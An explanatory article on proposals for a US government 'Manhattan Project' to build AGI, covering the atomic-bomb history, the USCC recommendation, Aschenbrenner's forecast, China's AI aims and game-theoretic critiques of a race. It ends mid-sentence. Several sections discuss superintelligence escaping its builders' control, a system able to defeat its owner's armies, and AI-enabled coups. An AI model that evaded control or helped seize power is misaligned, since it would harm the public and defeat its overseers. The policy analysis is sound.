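# The "Manhattan Project for AI": proposals for a national race to superintelligence, their critics and the international alternative

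## The atomic bomb programme and how far AI resembles it

A "Manhattan Project for AI" is a proposed United States government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly, modelled on the programme that produced the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Most of the proposals rely on a race framing, the claim that AI development is a contest between states, here the United States and China, and that one of them will win, so the main danger is coming second. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended such a programme.

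People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" loosely. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) define it by three features: the US government starts the project, it pools the computing resources that private companies now hold, and investment in computing reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. Hendrycks and his co-authors also apply the name to corporate efforts to build superintelligence that are already under way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a programme of safety research, and its author concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project also predate the AI debate. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine,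 2009), a comparison written for Congress, records that the House of Representatives voted down a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" by 256 to 172 in June 2009.

### The wartime programme

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading scientist, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched how a nuclear chain reaction might release that power. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium in 1938. In the summer of 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible.

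The American bomb programme began slowly. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium, and the first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for the experiments that Szilard and Enrico Fermi were running at Columbia University. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, locked the British report in a safe, and key American physicists learned of its findings only after an Australian colleague flew over in August to find out what had happened to it. The full effort began in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to follow the same course. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will neglect AI for years and then mobilise suddenly, once scientists agree on what is coming and officials become alarmed.

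Roosevelt gave the work to the army because it knew how to run large construction projects. The Corps of Engineers set up its Manhattan District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command the following month. Nobody knew which process would yield enough bomb material, so the army built plants for two fuels at once, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos designed the weapons. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and Stine puts its cost at $2.2 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million. The production plants took more than four fifths of the money. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted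 to a "blank check" while remaining, by Groves's account, "completely in the dark".

The scientists hurried because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. German leaders had considered a crash programme in 1942 but decided against it because Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists thought a bomb would take years. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a Manhattan Project intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945 to the first test in July and the bombing of Japan in August.

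Opponents of an AI project emphasize this point. A critic in Common Dreams wrote that the German threat "had largely subsided" by the time the atomic project gathered momentum. That is correct, but a little unfair to the people of 1942, who had good reason to fear German physics and no way to check on its progress. The project is harder to defend from the winter of 1944, when its leaders had evidence that Germany had dropped out and the programme had acquired enough other purposes to continue without a rival.

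Wartime secrecy hid the project from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, whose spies penetrated it. Diplomats failed to agree on international control in 1946, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly.

### Product, customer and owner

In 2009 Stine examined whether the Manhattan Project was a useful model for energy research, and two of her tests apply well to AI. The first is whether the goal is clear. The bomb programme had a single goal and an obvious way to tell when it had succeeded, while energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted. The second is who the customer is. The government was the only buyer of atomic bombs, whereas energy technology has to find a private market.

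AI looks much more like energy on both counts. No single test will settle whether a system is AGI, as the desert test settled whether the bomb worked, and the companies that build AI sell it to anyone who pays. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made the same point in a chart comparing the two technologies: both are dual-use and set off arms races, but only AI is general-purpose, decentralised, often openly available and led by the private sector. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) went further, arguing that treating AI as a class of weapons at all is a category error, since states are really competing over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. A writer in Lawfare blamed the Manhattan framing for the belief that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence confers a decisive advantage. Advocates of a national project could choose a more specific target,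 such as AI that can do AI research by itself, but that would still be only one of the technology's thousands of uses.

Ownership also differs. The government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, although contractors built and ran them. Private companies own today's leading models and most of the machines that train them, and their chief executives decide what to release. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) takes up this contrast in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay on what nuclear analogies reveal and hide. She observes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others, and she thinks it useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually contribute to harm on a comparable scale.

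According to Gibbons, the comparison obscures how AI causes harm. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas a released model does damage when people who obtain it use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nuclear history has no counterpart to the public release of such a capability. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats.

Her point about sole authority also bears on Aschenbrenner's proposal. He wants superintelligence under government command because no "random CEO" should hold such power, and he trusts the courts, the constitution and military norms to keep restraining the state. But in the nuclear chain of command that he takes as his model, the president alone can order a strike. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first.

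### Electricity or the bomb

Aschenbrenner does not deny that AI is general-purpose, but he claims that AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet" and that civilian uses will have to wait for military ones. Nuclear energy and aviation both followed that order. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the military, in a programme that cost more than the atomic bomb, and later applied what it learned from its bombers to the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge of superintelligence in the same way, since a lead of a few months could decide a war.

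One can accept all his forecasts about the technology and still reject that conclusion. Every tank and missile, and every factory that makes them, depends on electricity, yet no government mounted a Manhattan Project to monopolise it. The same goes for steel, explosives and computing. States buy these things, often without being the largest buyer. They can leave the early stages of production open because they guard the last few. An adversary with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies in how much of the supply chain governments control.

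The electricity argument therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into something a military can use. If a defence ministry must combine the model with secret data, tools and plans before it is useful, the ministry can protect those and buy the model like any other customer. But if the model can do the whole job on request, the model itself is the secret to protect. Some evidence from 2024 supported the first view. In a test of real software engineering, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while an AI agent built around such a model solved 14% to 23%. Those figures are now badly out of date as a measure of what models can do, and the argument weakens as models can do more without help.

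The comparison with electricity has another weakness. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, whereas nobody can steal a country's electricity industry by copying a file. Hendrycks and his co-authors complain that comparisons with electricity understate the danger to national security. Yet the reason they give for fearing superintelligence is that it would speed up all future military innovation, which is a claim about its generality. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* draws nearly the opposite lesson from that generality, arguing that strategists should study how states controlled, or failed to control, earlier information technologies.

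The two sides may be closer on institutions than they sound. Aschenbrenner says that his project need not mean literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That already goes some way towards making the government a buyer, though he would not leave the core research team or the model weights to the market.

### Secrecy and the rival

Secrecy matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. The stolen design of the plutonium bomb helped the Soviet Union a great deal, but the country still had to build reactors and processing plants, which had taken most of the American money. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Secrecy is also harder to keep for AI, because the companies began as ordinary commercial firms and their data centres are too large to hide. Aschenbrenner proposes extreme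 vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure government facilities. The Manhattan Project's record is only partly reassuring about such measures, since the army imposed strict controls from the beginning and spies still got in.

Those controls also hindered research, which may explain why some writers take a different lesson from the period. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is now the one applying them.

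The United States knows far more about Chinese AI than it knew about German physics in 1942. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can test. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies had roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. But the United States was wrong about Germany's intentions. Germany had the physicists and chose not to race for a bomb, and counting chips would not show whether China has chosen to race to superintelligence.

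### The money

*Superintelligence Strategy* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) without naming a year. Stine makes clear that this was its share in the year of peak funding. The project's total cost of $2.2 billion, spread over five years, was about 1% of one wartime year's GDP.

The programme's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $130 billion a year in today's economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported a current-account deficit of $190.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or 2.4% of GDP, which implies annual GDP of about $31.8 trillion. Output in current dollars then grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in early 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). At that pace, GDP would have reached roughly $33 trillion by the autumn. Berg and Ho got $122 billion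 using the smaller GDP of 2025.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, nearly takes in that much in three months. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Those are worldwide sales. If American companies buy in proportion to the 70% of computing power that they already control, they are spending around $300 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products alone:

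| | Per year | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to 2026 | about $130 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share in the Apollo years, applied to 2026 | about $265 billion | 0.8% |
| Estimated US purchases of Nvidia data-centre products | about $300 billion | 0.9% |

The last row is a rough estimate, since a share of existing machines may differ from a share of new orders. It probably understates private AI investment, because it leaves out buildings, power, salaries and other makers' chips. Second Line of Defense's *AI and International Security* (2026) cites an OpenAI paper's claim that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

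A government that matched the Manhattan Project's effort would thus spend less than half of what American companies already spend with one supplier. The money might not buy many more chips, either. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the spending in the AI investment boom goes to imported goods, and a new buyer with $130 billion would partly bid up the price of what foreign factories can make.

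Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is some 10,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend. Their first method assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, which was $244 billion a year on 2025 figures, with four fifths going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year. Training one model on the pooled chips for 100 days, at 40% of their top speed, would then take 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Their second method assumed no new public money. They projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, at about $230 billion a year on average, and calculated that one project with the use of nearly all those chips could reach 3 × 10²⁹. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City draws on average, which they thought gas plants already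 planned for 2027 could supply.

They estimated that putting the country's chips under one organisation would, by itself, multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. A government could also get power plants built sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. They listed several reasons their projection could be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might cut off the chips that the project was meant to pool, and very large training runs need a sequence of smaller trial runs that money does little to shorten. Money itself looks like the smallest obstacle, since private purchases seem to have exceeded the spending they projected.

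Pooling would cause a problem that the wartime project did not face, because the chips already have users and the companies have investors who expect a return. The historian Adam Tooze regards this as the great difference between the two cases. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he relays a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

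## The proposals for an American project and the evidence behind them

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, five months before the USCC made its recommendation, and his argument is much more detailed than the commission's. He presents it mainly as a forecast that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He calls this The Project, and elsewhere dates its start to "late 26/27/28". He also thinks the country should want such a project, and he gives five reasons.

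### How the project would begin

The forecast begins with AI earning the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outdoing people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. In 2027 or 2028 AI agents start to take over software engineering and other office work. At some point officials become frightened, perhaps because a model helps a novice make a biological weapon or breaks into critical computer systems by itself, or because investigators discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading labs. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is near. Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

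Aschenbrenner's evidence that the US government can change course so sharply comes mostly from March 2020. Within weeks of officials playing down Covid, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. That shows how fast a frightened government can spend, but it is weaker evidence that the government would take over AI research. Operation Warp Speed, that year's vaccine programme, paid competing companies without merging them.

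He doesn't insist that the government nationalise the labs either. It might use defence contracts to bring them into a joint venture with the cloud companies. The labs might agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. He points out that private companies are never allowed to possess an assembled nuclear weapon, so his project would leave more in private hands than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction. He also wants Congress to be informed, which it wasn't in the 1940s, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

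### Five reasons for state control

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power, because he expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that the military would have to replace it. In his view, the first job would be defence against superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy the nuclear deterrent in a first strike. The threat to the deterrent matters most, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at its rival's mercy. Specialists disagree about how serious that threat is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

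His second reason is the chain of command. He writes that the AI labs' special self-governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The state's checks have lasted for centuries, and he lists generals' refusal to follow illegal orders among them. But he adds in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the help of the lab's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose forces ran on AI, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how the generals' refusal would still protect anyone.

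He thinks the risk of theft is nearly enough by itself to justify a government project. In his view, the labs are not on course to keep out North Korea, let alone China, and only the government can supply the intelligence, vetting and physical protection they would need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, offers more support for his account of the threat than for his remedy. The Harrises concluded that today's AI data centres are open to Chinese espionage and sabotage, partly because so many of their components come from China. A government that took over the existing sites would inherit these weaknesses. Intelligence agencies could also help to guard several private labs without merging them, though each additional lab would give spies another target.

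Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for safety decisions. He imagines officials with ambiguous but worrying safety results. They could delay the next training run by three months, but the latest intelligence is that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. Somebody has to decide quickly, and he wants a chain of command that takes such decisions seriously. A single project could also choose to give up part of its lead to be more careful, which competing companies could do only if they all agreed. He admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he claims that startups under commercial pressure would do worse.

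Finally, he wants the United States and its allies to have a clear lead over authoritarian rivals. They would use that lead to harden their own defences, keep superintelligence from terrorists and hostile states, and shut down any dangerous system others had carelessly built.

Much of this depends on preventing theft. If a rival can copy the model weights, the United States loses its lead and the time that lead provides for careful decisions about safety. Security is therefore the best argument for government involvement, but it supports guarding buildings and vetting staff more directly than merging the companies.

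### What the Commission recommended

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve it. The first recommendation asks Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These standards differ, because a system that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to most definitions of superintelligence. The definition therefore leaves unclear when the programme would have achieved its goal.

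The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give a "DX" rating to items in the "AI ecosystem".

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can give an order one of two priority ratings, DO or the higher DX. A supplier must fill DO orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few of its most urgent programmes, such as the Trident nuclear missile. Suppose a factory can make 100 transformers this year. The AGI project orders 50 with a DX rating, the Navy orders 40 with a DO rating, and a private utility orders 80 with no rating. The project gets its 50 and the Navy its 40, while the utility gets 10 and waits for the other 70. The rating moves a buyer up the queue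 but doesn't increase the factory's output. It also binds only companies under American jurisdiction, so it could not compel a chip plant in Taiwan to fill the project's orders first.

The Commission described a large purchasing programme, which is very different from Los Alamos and not obviously the same as Aschenbrenner's merged national laboratory. It specified no budget, deadline or agency to run the programme. It also offered no plan for making AGI safe or protecting it from theft, and did not ask for secrecy.

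Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a few more details in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the government would contract with AI companies, as it had with industry for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which did not address whether either government could control it. He did accept that there were risks to confront along the way. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, thought the administration would accept some regulation as the field developed, and he worried more about complacency.

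The Commission does not appear to have repeated its AGI proposal in 2025. None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) publicly proposes an AGI programme, although one of them, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified. The nearest equivalent in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is "Quantum First", a national goal for quantum computing by 2030. It is more specific than the AGI proposal, as it names three fields of application and lists laboratories and institutes to fund.

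The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, mentions no AGI programme among the report's 30 recommendations. The AI proposals it describes are defensive. One would require independent security reviews before Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Schriver and Kuiken, who sponsored the idea of an AGI programme, are still on the Commission, now as chair and vice chair.

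### Whether China is racing

When the 2024 report appeared, another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, explained the recommendation by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. Aschenbrenner had been more careful, predicting that China would probably have launched a formidable AGI effort by the time Washington took AGI seriously.

The Commission's report does not support Helberg's claim. It has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. It also makes some elementary mistakes, such as referring to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and describing OpenAI as a model. It describes China's intentions largely as a wish to lead the world in AI and withstand American restrictions, which are the aims of an ordinary, if large, industrial policy. The best-known statement of the wish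 to lead is the State Council's 2017 plan, which aimed for world leadership and an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In 2024, market forecasters expected the Chinese industry to reach about that size by 2030 anyway.

In the commissioners' defense, a plan from 2017 cannot show what Chinese leaders privately concluded after ChatGPT appeared, and getting a chatbot's name wrong does not mean they are wrong that AGI would matter enormously. The commissioners also receive classified briefings, so they may have seen evidence that they could not print. But readers of the public report cannot check the claim that would justify its first recommendation.

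Kuiken's defence doesn't depend on that evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, two months after the report, and came closer to the leading American companies than many people had expected. So he was right to plan for being surprised by what Chinese companies could do. R1 was much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. In 2025 the USCC reasoned the same way about quantum computing, presuming that China was racing and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

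A presumption like this is a sensible reason for precautions that take little effort, but it is harder to accept as the basis for a national crash programme, because no observation could count against it. If China seems not to be racing, it may be hiding its efforts. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

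Most of the evidence since then suggests that the Chinese state has been pursuing a different goal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the Commission's own senior analysts, describes a "fundamentally different theory" of how a country comes to lead in AI. American labs invest in ever larger models, while China wants cheap models in every factory, hospital and government office, and expects the data from their use to improve the next generation. The State Council made this its organising principle in August 2025 with the AI+ Initiative. Chinese documents do use a phrase often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Luong explains that it means broadly capable AI and does not imply equality with human minds. Some alarming translations may result from missing this distinction.

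Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. Among the models with public figures for that year, the largest American training run used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one.

Other specialists agree about China's aim. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on their industry. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went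 further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the evidence about China fell well short of supporting the story of a race to superintelligence.

American export controls weaken this evidence because they keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. A government that wanted to race but couldn't would also spend less, train smaller models and make the most of cheap ones. Luong acknowledges that China may have chosen its approach or been forced into it. Some Chinese companies, as distinct from the state, do have the larger ambition. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

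The publication of model weights is better evidence than the spending, because a government that expected the first AGI to decide a war would have little reason to let its companies give away their best work. This evidence is still not conclusive, since a country that is behind gains users and collaborators by publishing and could stop if it caught up.

The newest congressional evidence also describes a contest for markets. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report from November, found that China uses state policy and capital to spread open-weight models so that other countries come to depend on them. The chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought and later had to remove at public expense. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the United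 States has reason to respond. But building AGI first would do little about the cheap Chinese models that American businesses have already installed. The first action the report proposes is to build an American alternative to them.

### What Washington has done

The Trump administration has invoked the Manhattan Project more than it has followed its model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI on them and speed up discovery in fields such as fusion and materials. Leading AI companies have signed agreements to take part, which resembles the contracting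 Kuiken envisioned, but the order does not make AGI the goal.

The vocabulary moved closer to Aschenbrenner's in the autumn of 2026. Trump issued an executive order on "Super Intelligence" in September. On 4 October, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026), he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the national security state would get involved, and an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is a step in that direction. A task force is still a long way from a laboratory. His more specific predictions look like this in early December 2026:

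| What Aschenbrenner expects | Position so far |
| --- | --- |
| The leading labs merge into a national effort | They remain separate companies and compete with one another |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | No such move is public |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Private companies are paying for most of the build-up |

None of the three has happened, but it is too early to call his forecast wrong, because the period it covers has only just begun and runs to the end of 2028. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy and then to move all at once, so a quiet 2026 roughly fits his prediction.

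Private funding is harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's account, because he assumed that building at this scale would need money from Congress, and that its appropriations would bring the labs under government direction. According to estimates that Luong cites, four companies alone were to invest more than $400 billion in 2026. With private investors paying, the government has less to offer the labs in return for merging and would need another reason to make them do so. The most likely reason is probably a major theft of model weights, since Aschenbrenner himself expects the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to be a large part of what eventually prompts the government to act.

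## Why critics say a race would defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts two premises held by advocates of a race should be frightened of the race itself. The first is Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer defend themselves or deter an attack. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper doesn't defend either premise. An advocate who holds both could concede that China is not yet racing and still want the United States to hurry, for fear of coming second.

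### Three dangers from two premises

If American superintelligence would neutralise the Chinese and Russian nuclear deterrents, leaders in Beijing and Moscow have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might think they could attack data centres and chip plants with cyberattacks or conventional weapons without the conflict escalating. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the countries falling behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

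They see only three ways for a project to avoid this danger, and none does much to help the case for one. First, rivals might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. Second, rivals might believe they could win, and so prefer competing to fighting. That requires a close race, which would leave no spare months for the safety work Aschenbrenner wanted. Third, the United States might hide how far it had got.

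Katzke and Futerman think hiding such a project is very unlikely to work, because a foreign power can watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The Manhattan Project leaked even before there were satellites. If a rival's spies can get in, it can copy the work and erase the American lead, but if security keeps them out, force is its only way to keep up. This argument is harder to answer than a general warning about arms races, because better security, the obvious remedy for espionage, makes an attack more likely. A project might still surprise its rivals, who could see a data centre from orbit without knowing whether the system inside was a month or three years from superintelligence.

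If superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat the world's armies could defeat its owner's too. The first builder gets such an advantage only if capabilities jump quickly, because otherwise rivals would see the change coming and either catch up or intervene. A quick jump, perhaps from AI systems improving their successors, leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling them. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument wouldn't persuade someone who thinks control is easy at any speed, but it should worry an advocate of a race who is unsure.

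Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign rivals, so Aschenbrenner's warning about a coup by a company's chief executive applies equally to a project leader or one part of the security establishment. The system would need to refuse unconstitutional orders from its operators, as soldiers are supposed to. Deciding which orders it should refuse requires public debate, which a fast and secret project would not allow.

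Some defenders of racing reply that slowing down gains little, because safety researchers need the newest models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept this premise for the sake of argument. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. A government could try to compensate by doubling the safety staff, but competition would pull those people towards making models more capable. Much safety research also consists of testing models for danger, and the tests have little value if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails one.

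Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the leading country would gain a decisive advantage. It might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, not just one, and a rival that could steal model weights would rarely fall that far behind. This makes winning less valuable, but it also weakens part of the case against racing, since a rival has less reason to start a war when less is at stake.

### What the payoffs assume

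Even if all these dangers are real, the race could still be unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate unless the other defects.

Their payoff table has a wrinkle. It gives 10,10 if both states cooperate, 1,1 if both defect, and 2,0 where the row player cooperates and the column player defects. By the usual convention the first number belongs to the row player. Read that way, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and the racer gets 0, so holding back is always better and there is no dilemma. The text clearly intends the opposite, which comes out if the first number belongs to the column player. One state's payoffs are then:

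| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/9. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect.

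But these numbers are the paper's own assumptions, and changing them can change the result. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be the better choice only if the rival were more likely than not to do the same. At 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open about how much each assumption matters. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, as they think advocates see it, and change one payoff at a time. The last column gives the probability of restraint by the rival above which a state does better to hold back:

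| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Cooperation brings large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the paper says racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This slightly overstates the result, because racing still does at least as well in every case and better if the rival races. Only the final change turns the game into a trust dilemma, so on these figures the dangers of racing are not enough without some gain from working together. The paper does tell readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. It could also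 have made its case stronger by subtracting something for the risk that a state racing alone loses control of what it builds.

Katzke and Futerman give another example, which favors building over restraint. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build, because abstaining doubles the risk of disaster. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement cut the 20% risk below 10%.

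In this example, China has an 80% chance of holding back, about seven times the threshold in the payoff table, but the United States should still build because building, unlike in the table, has a 90% chance of ending well. The calculation leaves out war and the danger to democracy. If they added more than ten percentage points of risk to building, abstaining would be the better choice even without an agreement. It would also be the better choice for anyone who considered extinction sufficiently worse than defeat. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took that view of the possibility that the first test would ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis".

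In both examples, the rival's choice is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it depends partly on what one's own side does. If Washington began a crash programme, Beijing would conclude that it had to race as well. Since there is little sign so far that China is racing, the United States could cause the race it feared. They decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would do so no matter what, because they think no government will ever have that certainty.

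### When a pause would pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the payoffs from a model instead of choosing them. Dung is one of the authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each decide to race or pause. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs everyone *C*. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

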